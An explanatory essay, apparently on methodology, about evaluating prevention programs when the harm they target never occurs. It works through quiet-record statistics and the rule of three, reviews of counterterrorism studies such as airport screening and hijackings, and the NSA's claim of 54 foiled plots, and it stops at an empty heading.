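# Evaluating prevention programs whose success is that nothing happens

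## Why a quiet record says little about whether prevention worked

Counterterrorism units try to prevent attacks, dam inspectors try to prevent collapses, and public health agencies try to stop outbreaks from spreading. When a prevention program like these succeeds, the harmful event does not occur, so an evaluator has no successes to count. The event may also not occur for reasons unrelated to the program. The same difficulty affects airport security, nuclear deterrence, the computer repairs made before the year 2000 (people still dispute whether they were necessary), and grants to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence.

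Suppose a city set up an inspectorate for its chemical plants 25 years ago and has not had a major explosion since. The inspectors may have caught faults that would have caused one. The plants may have been safe all along, so that the inspectors had little to prevent. Or the plants may have been dangerous and the inspectors missed the serious faults, but the city was lucky. The record of explosions is the same in all three cases, so the city can't decide from the record alone whether to keep its inspectors, spend the money elsewhere, or urgently find better inspectors.

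Luck is the easiest of these explanations to forget. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. A run of 24 safe flights had a probability of about 79% if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right, so the safe record was only weak evidence for the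 managers' estimate over the engineers'.

### The vocabulary of evaluation

An evaluator needs to know the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the program, to tell these explanations apart. Someone who takes a remedy and gets over a cold in a week cannot credit the remedy without some idea of how long the cold would have lasted anyway. A related quantity is the *base rate*, or how often the harm occurs per year, or per case, without the program. For a commuter considering a bicycle lock, the base rate is the share of unlocked bicycles that thieves take from the station rack each year. If that share is close to zero, even an excellent lock will prevent almost no thefts.

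An *outcome measure* tracks the harm itself, and an *output measure* tracks activity. A campaign against drowning can count drownings (outcome) or swimming lessons (output). GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the audit office of the US Congress, makes the same distinction between the services a program delivers and the results it seeks. Programs against rare disasters tend to have many output measures and an outcome measure that stays at zero.

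An *impact evaluation* estimates a program's effect by comparing what happened with a credible counterfactual. *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, British government guidance in its May 2026 version, gives the example of randomly choosing households to receive a leaflet about saving energy, then comparing their energy use with that of households that did not get one. When evaluators cannot assign cases at random, they fall back on comparing treated and untreated cases in a *quasi-experiment*. For example, they might compare two similar towns when only one lowers its speed limit.

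The guidance ranks study designs by how confidently they let an evaluator attribute a change to a policy. Random assignment ranks highest, followed closely by well-matched quasi-experiments. Studies that look only at the treated cases before and after, with no comparison group, rank lowest, and a quiet record is evidence of this kind. The guidance also lists conditions that make impact evaluation harder: a small expected effect, a long chain of causes between policy and outcome, a simultaneous national launch, and targeting so thorough that it leaves no comparable untreated group. A national program against a rare catastrophe can easily meet all of these conditions.

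The last term is *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases we observe are not a fair sample of all cases. Old houses look better built than new ones partly because people tore down the bad old ones. In prevention, the selection often lies in when a program starts. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examines what became a standard case. Traffic accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut in 1955, the highest total of the decade up to then. Two days before Christmas, the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for at least 30 days. Suspensions, the output measure, rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths in 1956 fell to 284, and Ribicoff claimed to have saved forty lives.

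Campbell and Ross asked what else could explain the fall in deaths. Governors crack down after terrible years, and an ordinary year usually follows a terrible one whatever the governor does, a pattern statisticians call regression toward the mean. When Campbell and Ross plotted deaths from 1951 to 1959, the fall after the crackdown was less than half the size of the rise just before it, and barely larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. They thought the deaths of 1955 had plausibly caused the crackdown, which made it less likely that the crackdown had caused the lower figure of 1956. They noted that the effects of an earthquake would have been easier to study, because a town's earlier condition does not cause the earthquake.

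Connecticut at least had around 300 deaths a year to analyze.

### Twenty-five quiet years

With no events at all, simple arithmetic shows how little the record can contribute. Suppose that without effective inspection the city with the chemical plants has a 2% chance of a major explosion in any year, and that inspection, if it works, halves this to 1%. Suppose also that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The probability of 25 quiet years is then

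- 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60 if inspection has no effect, and
- 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78 if inspection works.

Dividing 0.78 by 0.60 gives a *likelihood ratio* of about 1.29, which means the quiet record is 1.29 times as probable if the inspectors are effective as it is if they are useless. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A citizen who began 50% confident that the inspectors are effective, or at odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1.29 to 1, or about 56%, a rise of six percentage points after 25 years without an explosion.

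A likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the same citizen's confidence that inspection works from 50% to about 95%. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, so reaching 20 would take ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99/0.98), or about 295 quiet years. Even with effective inspectors, the chance of going that long without an explosion is only about 5%. An explosion is half as likely in any given year if inspection works, so a single one would halve the odds that it does, and it would take about 68 quiet years to restore them.

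A more effective program would not make the evidence much stronger. Even if inspectors removed the risk entirely, 25 quiet years would raise the ratio only to 1.66 and the citizen's belief to 62%. The base rate matters much more, because a quiet record is decent evidence about frequent harms but very poor evidence about rare ones. If a program halved a danger's yearly chance from 50% to 25%, eight quiet years would raise the ratio above 20.

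The calculation so far assumes that the 2% is known. In real disputes, people often disagree about the base rate itself, so the arithmetic should include the possibility that the plants were never very dangerous. Suppose that on this account the yearly risk is 0.1%, with or without inspectors, and that the citizen initially considers each account equally likely.

| Account | Yearly chance of explosion | Probability of 25 quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
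|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection has no effect; luck held | 2% | 0.60 | 33% | 26% |
| Inspection halved the risk | 1% | 0.78 | 33% | 33% |
| The threat was small | 0.1% | 0.98 | 33% | 41% |

After the quiet years, belief that the inspectors work is as strong as it was at the start. Luck has become a less likely explanation and a small threat a more likely one, and the city needs its inspectors least if the threat is small. Different starting beliefs would give different numbers, but a quiet record is always more likely in a safe city than in a dangerous city with good protection.

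### The rule of three

A different calculation estimates how high the risk could be when nothing has happened. It comes from medicine, where surgeons report series of operations without a death. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. This result is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major injury to a blood vessel that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the record was compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

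If each year counts as a trial, 25 quiet years give an upper bound of 3/25, or 12% a year. (The exact figure is 11.3%, since 25 is a little small for the approximation.) The city therefore cannot rule out an average of one explosion every nine years or so. It would need 150 quiet years to bring the bound down to 2%. Counting each plant separately doesn't help. Forty plants over 25 years make 1,000 plant-years and a bound of 0.3% a year per plant, which adds up to 12% a year across the city's forty plants.

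The rule depends on assumptions that prevention programs often break. The trials must be independent, which they are not when attackers learn from earlier attempts. The rate must stay constant, although plants age and enemies change. And someone must be able to notice the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary, where no reports from 99% of a city's residents would mean much more than no reports from 10%, and only if the residents answer truthfully. Detection is a bigger problem for spying inside a computer network, which may go unnoticed for years, than for explosions, which are hard to miss.

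People also misuse the bound by treating it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discussed a new X-ray contrast agent in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, which nobody would take as a best guess. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a belief centered on the old agent's record and estimated the risk at 0.022%. But with no events in the data, the result depends mostly on the starting belief. With only 20 patients, the upper bound ranged from near zero to 13%, depending on which supposedly neutral starting belief the statistician picked.

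A cautious-looking bound can also mislead. One researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the researchers' own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The "conservative" bound understated the danger to the child. In evaluating prevention, it would overstate the program's benefit. If an official entered 12% as the city's yearly risk when 2% was the better estimate, halving the risk would appear to have six times its real benefit.

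### The preparedness paradox and its mirror image

People usually skip this arithmetic and just choose an explanation for the quiet. One common mistake, called the *preparedness paradox*, is to think a danger was exaggerated when preparation prevented the harm. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), wrote that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward," and asked how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. One of Tabarrok's critics had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. Tabarrok replied that it never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries cut the chemicals responsible.

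The opposite error is to credit a program with holding back a threat that was never serious. In an old joke, a man sells tiger repellent in a town without tigers and cites their absence as proof that it works. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, an essay prompted by the year 2000 computer repairs, uses the joke to illustrate how similar an overblown response and a successful one look from outside. Ribicoff's claim about forty lives is a milder version of this error, since the danger was real but he mistakenly credited the crackdown with the entire fall in deaths.

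Both errors assume a single explanation for why an event did not happen. Knowing about the preparedness paradox does not prevent the mirror error and may encourage it, because people can use the paradox to answer any critic. If an agency treats quiet as proof of success and an attack as proof that it needs more money, no record can count against it. One person Slate interviewed about the year 2000 repairs noted that success in avoiding a problem leaves no evidence of the success. That is a fair explanation of why good programs struggle to prove that they work, but it gives no reason to think that any particular program does.

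### Evidence that can stand in for the missing event

When evaluators can learn little from a quiet record, one option is to compare places that have the program with places that don't. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes monthly traffic deaths in San Diego and Arizona, where the trend changed after new driving laws. The trend showed no comparable shift in El Paso, Texas, where the law had not changed in any relevant way. El Paso suggests what would have happened without the new laws, which makes it harder to attribute the change to something that affected the whole country, such as safer cars. Comparing many places also gives evaluators more events to study. A hundred cities, each with a 2% yearly risk of an explosion, would have about two explosions a year in total. The method fails when a single program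 covers everyone. It can also mislead when an adversary responds to protection by moving to an unprotected target, because the protected places then look safer although the total harm has not fallen.

A second option is to test the mechanism. Explosions may be too rare to study, but an evaluator can hide faults in a plant at any time and count how many the inspectors find. Near misses are also useful evidence. Feynman argued that if a rocket's chance of failure is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will show problems and near failures, and that the shuttle's eroded seals were such a warning. Both kinds of evidence help distinguish an effective program from a lucky one. They are much weaker evidence of whether the threat was real, since inspectors could find every hidden fault in plants that were never going to explode.

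Case reconstruction starts with an incident that an agency says its program stopped. The investigator asks how far the danger had developed, what other safeguards were in place, and what would probably have happened without the program's intervention. The British guidance *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* covers this style of reasoning under theory-based methods, which examine whether an intervention had an effect, and how and why. The main hazard is selection, since the agency usually decides which incidents to present and has a strong incentive to present its best.

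An analyst who cannot tell how much harm a program prevented can still use break-even analysis to calculate how much it would have to prevent to justify its cost. The analyst can then judge whether a threat of that size is believable.

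## What reviews of counterterrorism research found

Counterterrorism seems a promising place to find such evidence, because governments have spent heavily on it and attacks happen often enough worldwide for researchers to keep databases of them. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) noted that US spending on homeland security outside the defense department had grown from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005, and asked whether the programs worked. The Campbell Collaboration is a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy, in which researchers set rules in advance for which studies count, then apply them to every study they can find.

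### From 20,000 studies to seven

Lum and colleagues collected 6,415 books and 14,006 articles on terrorism. More than half of the articles were from 2001 and 2002. Based on their abstracts, about 96% of the peer-reviewed articles offered theory or opinion, and only 3% analyzed data. The researchers searched the collection for words such as "evaluation" and "effectiveness" and, with some later additions, ended up with 354 works. On closer reading, 80 of these seemed to involve some kind of evaluation, and 21 of the 80 used at least a minimal test to connect a program with a result. The other 59 included descriptions of how a program ran, untested claims of success, and surveys of how prepared people felt.

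Lum and colleagues rated rigor on a five-point scale from criminology, on which randomized experiments score 5 and simple correlations score 1 or 2. They required a score of about 3, which calls for a comparison of cases with and without the program, statistical controls, or a series of measurements before and after it began. Ten studies met this standard. Three were medical (a simulation of smallpox vaccination, a nerve-agent treatment tested on monkeys and a blood test for anthrax), and the reviewers set them aside because a search for terrorism research would miss most of the medical literature on the same subjects. None of the remaining seven was a randomized experiment.

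The often-quoted ratio of seven to 20,000 shows how rarely people who write about terrorism try to evaluate anything. It doesn't show that thousands of evaluations failed, because the 20,000 included news reports, opinion columns and advertisements. The reviewers also read only English-language material and had no access to classified work.

Four of the seven studies shared authors, and five drew on the same family of attack chronologies. The seven studies together produced 86 findings, each expressed as a change in the number of events per period, usually three months. The table gives the averages that Lum and colleagues calculated.

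| Intervention | Average change in events per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screening: effect on hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport screening: effect on other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Military retaliation, short run | +15.3 | +3.5 to +27.2 |
| A hard-line party in power in Spain, or the end of the Cold War | +6.2 | −0.5 to +12.8 |
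| Harsher punishment for hijackers | No discernible effect | Not pooled |
| UN resolutions without metal detectors | No discernible effect | Not pooled |

The retaliation result rests mainly on the US air raid on Libya in 1986, which followed the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. Attacks rose afterward, but the increase was mostly threats and bombings that hurt nobody, and the researchers found no clear long-run effect in either direction. The two political changes in the table are not really programs. The embassy result is also weaker than it sounds, because its interval, from −2.2 to +1.3, is compatible with a useful reduction in attacks as well as with none. It therefore gives no reason to remove the barriers.

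The interventions produced an average change of +0.3 events per period across all the findings precise enough to pool, with an interval from −1.0 to +1.6. Lum and colleagues offered this figure only as an illustration, because it combines different outcomes, such as hijackings, threats and deaths, and counts some by month and others by year.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airport screening has the best evidence of any measure in the review. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counted 124 hijackings of US aircraft, including failed attempts, from 1968 to 1972. From January 5, 1973, the government required airlines to search all passengers and carry-on bags for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years.

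Chance cannot explain a fall of that size. If hijackings had continued independently of one another at about 25 a year, the probability of a year with no more than one would have been less than one in a billion. Hijackers did imitate one another, which makes years with unusually few or many hijackings more likely than this calculation assumes, but not by enough to explain the fall.

Other factors besides screening could explain the fall in hijackings. On February 15, 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Cuba had been the favorite destination, although the share of hijackers trying to reach it had already dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Courts had begun to impose sentences averaging almost 30 years. A modification to the rear doors of some airliners had made it much harder to parachute out with a ransom, as a man using the name D. B. Cooper had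 done in 1971. Hijacking may also have been a worldwide fad that ended on its own.

Landes used foreign hijackings to test whether tougher American enforcement had merely coincided with the end of a fad. If it had, American rates of arrest and punishment should have tracked foreign hijackings about as well as domestic ones, but they did not. Hijackings also fell less abroad than in the United States. Foreign hijackings fell from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in 1973–76, a drop of about 60% in the annual average, while the American annual average fell by about 89%. If the American average had fallen only as much as the foreign one, there would have been about 40 American hijackings in 1973–76 instead of 11. This comparison probably understates the effect of American security, because other countries were tightening theirs as well.

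A different estimate comes from projecting the pre-1973 pattern forward. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) report Landes's conclusion that there would have been 41 to 67 additional hijackings by the end of 1976 if screening had not been introduced and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. They also say Landes found that longer sentences reduced hijackings, whereas Lum and colleagues, working from one of Landes's statistical models, found no discernible effect of punishment. Reviewers can draw different lessons from the same study depending on which of its results they use.

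Most of the later studies used an *interrupted time series*. The analyst predicts the number of attacks in each period from the numbers in earlier periods, then adds a term that switches on when the policy begins. In its simplest form,

- yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·Dₜ + error,

where yₜ is the number of hijackings in quarter *t*, and Dₜ is 0 before screening and 1 afterward. The counterfactual is the old pattern carried forward, and *c* is the immediate departure from it. Since each quarter also depends on the one before, the effect builds up to c/(1 − b) in the long run. If *b* were 0.5 and *c* were −3, screening would prevent three hijackings in its first quarter and eventually six per quarter.

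The weakness of this design is that its estimate of a program's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Screening and the Cuban agreement both began in the first quarter of 1973, so quarterly counts of American hijackings cannot separate their effects.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, applied the method to several kinds of attack at once. Their model let the number of kidnappings in a quarter depend on earlier hijackings as well as earlier kidnappings, so they could check whether attackers switched from one kind of attack to another. Using data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, they found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking. When Lum and colleagues pooled the findings on hijackings with those on other attacks, the increases and decreases roughly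 canceled out, leaving a change of −1.0 that they could not distinguish from zero.

Screening may still have reduced harm, because the pooled figure gives the hijacking of a full airliner the same weight as a bombing without casualties. The evidence that attackers switched to other kinds of attack is also weaker than the evidence that hijackings fell. Other attacks may have increased after 1973 for political reasons unrelated to airports, and analysts had no comparison like Landes's foreign hijackings to test this.

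Dugan and colleagues assembled data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003, with especially full information on 828, and modeled the time until the next attempt. New attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. But when the researchers separated hijackings by motive, the reduction was statistically significant only for those without a terrorist purpose. This result fits poorly with the idea that terrorists gave up hijacking for kidnapping. The conflict remains unresolved because the two teams used different data and definitions, and an effect too small to detect may still exist.

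### What later reviewers found

Seventeen years after the first Campbell review, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) published *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, an evidence map that charts which interventions researchers have tested and for which outcomes. They screened 63,763 records and found 70 eligible studies: 16 randomized trials, 52 quasi-experiments and two systematic reviews. Of these, 58 covered policing, a few covered courts, a few covered prisons, and none covered the supervision of offenders in the community.

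Only 14 of the 70 studies measured the number of terrorist incidents, and four measured deaths. Many of the rest examined whether agencies shared information, whether police departments adopted homeland security initiatives, or how well investigators detected deception and suspicious behavior. Seven of the 16 randomized trials measured the quality of investigations. Experiments are practical for questions like these because an interviewer can question many volunteers in a week, but the results don't directly measure whether attacks are prevented.

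The increase from seven studies to 70 does not mean that the evidence grew tenfold, because Sydes and colleagues accepted a much wider range of results than attacks alone. They left out measures by intelligence agencies and armed forces, as well as new laws, unless police, courts or prisons helped carry them out. They did not grade the individual trials and quasi-experiments, and a map of this kind shows what researchers have studied but not which measures worked.

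Programs that try to stop people from becoming extremists have attracted more evaluators. RAND's *How to evaluate counterterrorism policies and interventions* describes an inventory, commissioned by the Dutch justice ministry's research center, of 48 counterterrorism and extremism evaluations from 2013 to 2017. The researchers saw a growing volume of work, but some evaluations had designs that could not support firm conclusions about effects. Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc (2024), in *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs*, reviewed 74 program evaluations from 2001 to 2020. Of these, 32% reported success, 55% limited success and 8% failure. The judgment of success came largely from the people who ran the programs, their stakeholders or the evaluators, without a common standard, so the 32% is not a success rate in the usual sense. Some programs also did harm, such as leaving participants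 feeling stigmatized.

Reviews with stricter inclusion rules keep far fewer studies. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) describes a review of police efforts to build ties with communities. The review started with 2,273 candidate studies and included one. In a second review, of partnerships between police and other agencies, the same study was the only one that measured radicalization. That study evaluated a Muslim-led community program in the United States. Participants did somewhat better than the comparison group on several self-reported measures, but worse on making friends with people of other races.

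The evidence had changed little by the end of 2025, when *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work with people aged 19 and under. It included 29 studies, most of which examined how programs ran. Only one met the review's standard for testing effectiveness. In that study, at-risk young people in an East African city who received individual support at home and group sessions had about 82% lower odds of joining a violent extremist group than those who received group sessions alone. The interval around that estimate ran from a 10% to a 96% reduction, and the reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias. They drew no conclusion about whether such programs work, and warned against treating the lack of evidence as proof that the programs don't work.

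More reviews are planned. In *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation*, Valdebenito and Eisner (2025) set out a plan to pool results across programs and noted that rigorous evaluations were still scarce. In 2026 another team published a review plan, *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*. Pooling can make better use of small studies, but it cannot provide attack data that the original researchers never collected.

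### Why evaluations are few

The hardest problem is that attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people referred to a program would otherwise attempt an attack, and that the program halves that rate. A randomized trial would need roughly 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few programs will ever see that many people, so evaluators turn to attitudes, which they can measure in everyone. They then need separate evidence that a change in attitudes leads to less violence. The same Campbell update reports that messages designed to counter extremist arguments sometimes reduced hostility toward outsiders, but it reports little evidence that they affected people's intention to take part in violent extremism.

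Secrecy adds a selection effect, since agencies may have evaluations they have not published, and outsiders cannot tell whether these resemble the published ones. Lum and colleagues compared this with policing, where departments once believed they could not safely share crime data with researchers. Many later shared it, and the reviewers credited this with major improvements in police work.

Adversaries can adapt to prevention measures, so a displaced attack can look like a prevented one. Marchment, Clemmow and Gill (2025), in *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, write that an attack can shift to another place, time, target or method, or to new attackers who take the opportunity.

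This is partly why control groups are hard to find. The United States began screening passengers at all its airports on the same day, which left no unscreened American airports for comparison. Starting with half of the airports would have created a control group, but hijackers could have chosen to board at the others. Officials are understandably reluctant to run an experiment like that. They have less reason to avoid experiments that attackers cannot exploit, such as tests of how to train interviewers, and many of the trials that Sydes and colleagues found are of this type.

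The last obstacle is that funders have seldom asked for evaluations. Lum and colleagues describe a 2004 congressional hearing on effective strategies against terrorism. The subcommittee had the GAO examine whether the national strategies stated a purpose, set goals and assigned responsibilities, but nobody connected the strategies to attacks, recruitment or public fear. RAND attributes the shortage of evaluations partly to political pressure and the speed with which governments introduce new measures. Marchment and colleagues note that Australia's strategy for crowded places recommends barriers and gates without citing evidence that they work, and encourages owners to evaluate their security without explaining how. Funders cannot change the fact that attacks are rare, but they can require a baseline measurement and a comparison group before a program starts.

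### An illusion of knowledge?

Van Um and Pisoiu (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, found that substantially more research had been done since the 2006 review, but argued that it had created an "illusion of knowledge." Researchers had concentrated on Israel, Britain and the United States, and on a few controversial policies, especially the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. They had also reached opposite conclusions about the same policy because they measured different things. One supporter of American drone strikes pointed to an estimated 3,300 militants killed, while critics pointed to civilian deaths, new recruits for militant groups and damage to relations with Pakistan. These claims could all be true, and none of them shows whether there were fewer attacks.

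van Um and Pisoiu proposed keeping three levels apart. With terrorist financing, for example, a government can pass a law that allows it to freeze assets. It can then actually freeze them and leave a group short of money. Finally, the group may carry out fewer attacks. Success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next, since a group may find other funds or manage with less.

Van Um and Pisoiu were more concerned about whether a fall in attacks could be attributed to a particular policy. One researcher compared attacks in Afghanistan before and after the killing of insurgent leaders, without accounting for the other policies in force at the time. Israel combined targeted killings with roadblocks, raids and a separation wall, so a fall in attacks could reflect any of these, or a decision by the attackers to save their resources for something larger. Van Um and Pisoiu thought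 statistical controls and detailed case studies could make a causal claim more plausible but could not fully prove it.

The hijacking research is the best reply to this criticism. There were dozens of hijackings a year, so analysts could measure changes in their number and test rival explanations, such as that hijacking was a fad. Van Um and Pisoiu themselves accept that metal detectors reduced hijackings. They also point to research on Northern Ireland, where violence was frequent enough for LaFree, Dugan and Korte to test whether British interventions reduced republican attacks or provoked more, while allowing for loyalist violence and events such as Bloody Sunday. Criminologists still count screening as a success, and *Crime opportunity theory*, a 2026 review, lists it among the measures that reduced opportunities for crime.

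This reply works for frequent events, but it is less clear how far the lessons apply to rare and deadly ones. Many of the hijackers whom screening deterred wanted a free trip to Cuba or a ransom, and they had good reason to give up once arrest became nearly certain. Someone who expects to die in the attack has much less reason to care about arrest. The records also reflect this difference. The official US definition, which Dugan and colleagues used, counts a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reach their destination and are not killed or arrested at once. They point out that the hijackings of September 11, 2001 were unsuccessful under this definition.

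## The claim that NSA surveillance foiled 54 plots

When attacks are too rare to show a trend, agencies often point to the plots they have stopped. In June 2013 the journalist Glenn Greenwald and others began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents described two NSA programs. Officials replied that the programs had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist events, and soon gave the number as 54. Over the next year, reporters, outside researchers, a presidential panel and an oversight board all checked the claim.

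### Two programs behind one number

Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst could enter a number linked to a suspected terrorist and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 100 contacts, these three steps could reach a million numbers. The agency wanted everyone's records so that it could find accomplices whom nobody yet suspected.

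Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers the content of emails, calls and other messages. The government chooses foreigners it believes to be abroad and orders American companies to hand over their communications. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, but not the individual targets. If a target writes to an American, the NSA collects that message too.

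Officials usually gave a combined total for the two programs, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. In December 2013, a group of five experts appointed by Barack Obama to review the programs reported that Section 702 information had contributed in some degree to 53 of the 54 cases. NSA officials said phone records had contributed to 12.

### How "events" became "attacks"

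The ProPublica article *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how the figure spread. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, first presented it fairly cautiously, but others repeated it with fewer and fewer qualifications.

| Speaker in 2013 | Claim | Change from Alexander's version |
|---|---|---|
| Keith Alexander, June | The programs provided leads "to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events" in more than 20 countries | |
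| President Obama, June | The information averted at least 50 threats | Helping became averting |
| Rep. Mike Rogers, July | The programs "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times | Potential events became attacks |
| Rep. Joe Heck, July | Section 215 thwarted 54 plots against the US | Two programs became one, and a worldwide total became American |
| Rep. James Lankford, August | The phone program interrupted 54 plots inside the US | The plots moved onto American soil |

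The NSA added to the confusion. In a July talk, Alexander said that 42 of the 54 cases were plots and that the other 12 involved people who had given terrorists material support, but one of the slides read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED." In October, under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, Alexander agreed that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

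### How 225 investigations began

The list remains classified, so researchers at the think tank New America worked from known terrorism cases instead. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) covers 225 people whom US authorities had charged with terrorism crimes since September 11, 2001, or who had died before facing charges. All had joined or been inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The researchers used court records and news reports to find out what had started each investigation.

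Phone records helped start the investigations of four people (1.8%), but all four were defendants in the same case, so they represent a single success. Section 702 collection helped start the investigations of ten people (4.4%), and NSA surveillance under an unknown legal authority accounted for another three. Traditional methods started 60% of the investigations, including 40 that began with tips from families or communities and 36 with informants.

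These percentages are very uncertain because the researchers could not tell what had started the investigations of 62 people. If NSA surveillance had started all of those, its share would rise from 7.5% to 35%, though that is an extreme assumption, since at least 23 of the 62 cases involved an informant. Surveillance can also help after an investigation has begun.

The biggest limitation is that Bergen and colleagues studied people in the United States and Americans abroad, while 41 of the NSA's 54 cases had no American connection. The study is a good test of Heck and Lankford's claims about plots against the United States, but it provides little evidence about whether Section 702 helped stop attacks in other countries.

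### Questions to ask about a foiled plot

Even an accurate count of disrupted plots would not tell us how many attacks a tool prevented. An investigator also has to ask:

- What did the tool add to what officials already knew?
- Would they have found the plot by other means in time?
- Would an attack have followed if nobody had intervened?

The answers can greatly reduce the number of attacks a program appears to have prevented. Suppose a tool provided leads in 42 plots, each plot had a 30% chance of escaping notice without the tool, and a plot that escaped notice had a 20% chance of ending in an attack. The expected number of attacks prevented would be 42 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 2.5. Preventing two or three attacks might well justify a program, but the argument for it would be quite different from one based on 54 foiled plots. The same questions apply to similar claims, including AI companies'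 reports of disrupted misuse.

#### The New York subway plot

In September 2009, Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and had learned to make bombs in Pakistan, planned to attack the New York subway. Officials repeatedly cited the case in support of both programs. Erwin (2014), in *Connecting the Dots*, used court records and official statements to reconstruct the investigation day by day:

- **April 2009:** British intelligence obtained the email address of an al-Qaeda figure in Pakistan and shared it with the United States.
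- **September 6–7:** The NSA, watching that address under Section 702, intercepted coded messages from Zazi about a coming attack.
- **September 7:** The FBI opened an investigation and began watching Zazi's home.
- **September 9, morning:** Zazi set out for New York by car, and agents followed.
- **Night of September 9–10:** The FBI gave the NSA Zazi's phone number. A search of the bulk phone records connected it to a phone belonging to Adis Medunjanin, an accomplice.

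By the time the NSA searched the phone records, the FBI had been watching Zazi for about two days. Flight records had also shown that Zazi and Medunjanin left for Pakistan on the same plane in 2008. The search gave the FBI Medunjanin's phone number and confirmed his connection to Zazi, but Erwin, a former counterterrorism analyst, concluded that agents would probably have stopped the plot without the search.

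The emails mattered far more, because they led the FBI to Zazi. How much credit Section 702 deserves depends on what investigators would have done without it. If nobody had been reading the al-Qaeda figure's email, the FBI might not have found Zazi in time. But Bergen and colleagues pointed out that American officials had known about the address for five months, and argued that this would have been enough to get an ordinary warrant.

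That argument is easier to make after the fact. Analysts could not have known in April which of many suspicious addresses would matter in September, and a separate application for each would have taken time. An attack was a serious possibility, since Zazi had the training, had begun preparations and planned to strike around September 11. The subway case is therefore strong evidence for reading suspected terrorists' email, but weaker evidence for doing so without individual warrants.

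#### The San Diego cabdriver

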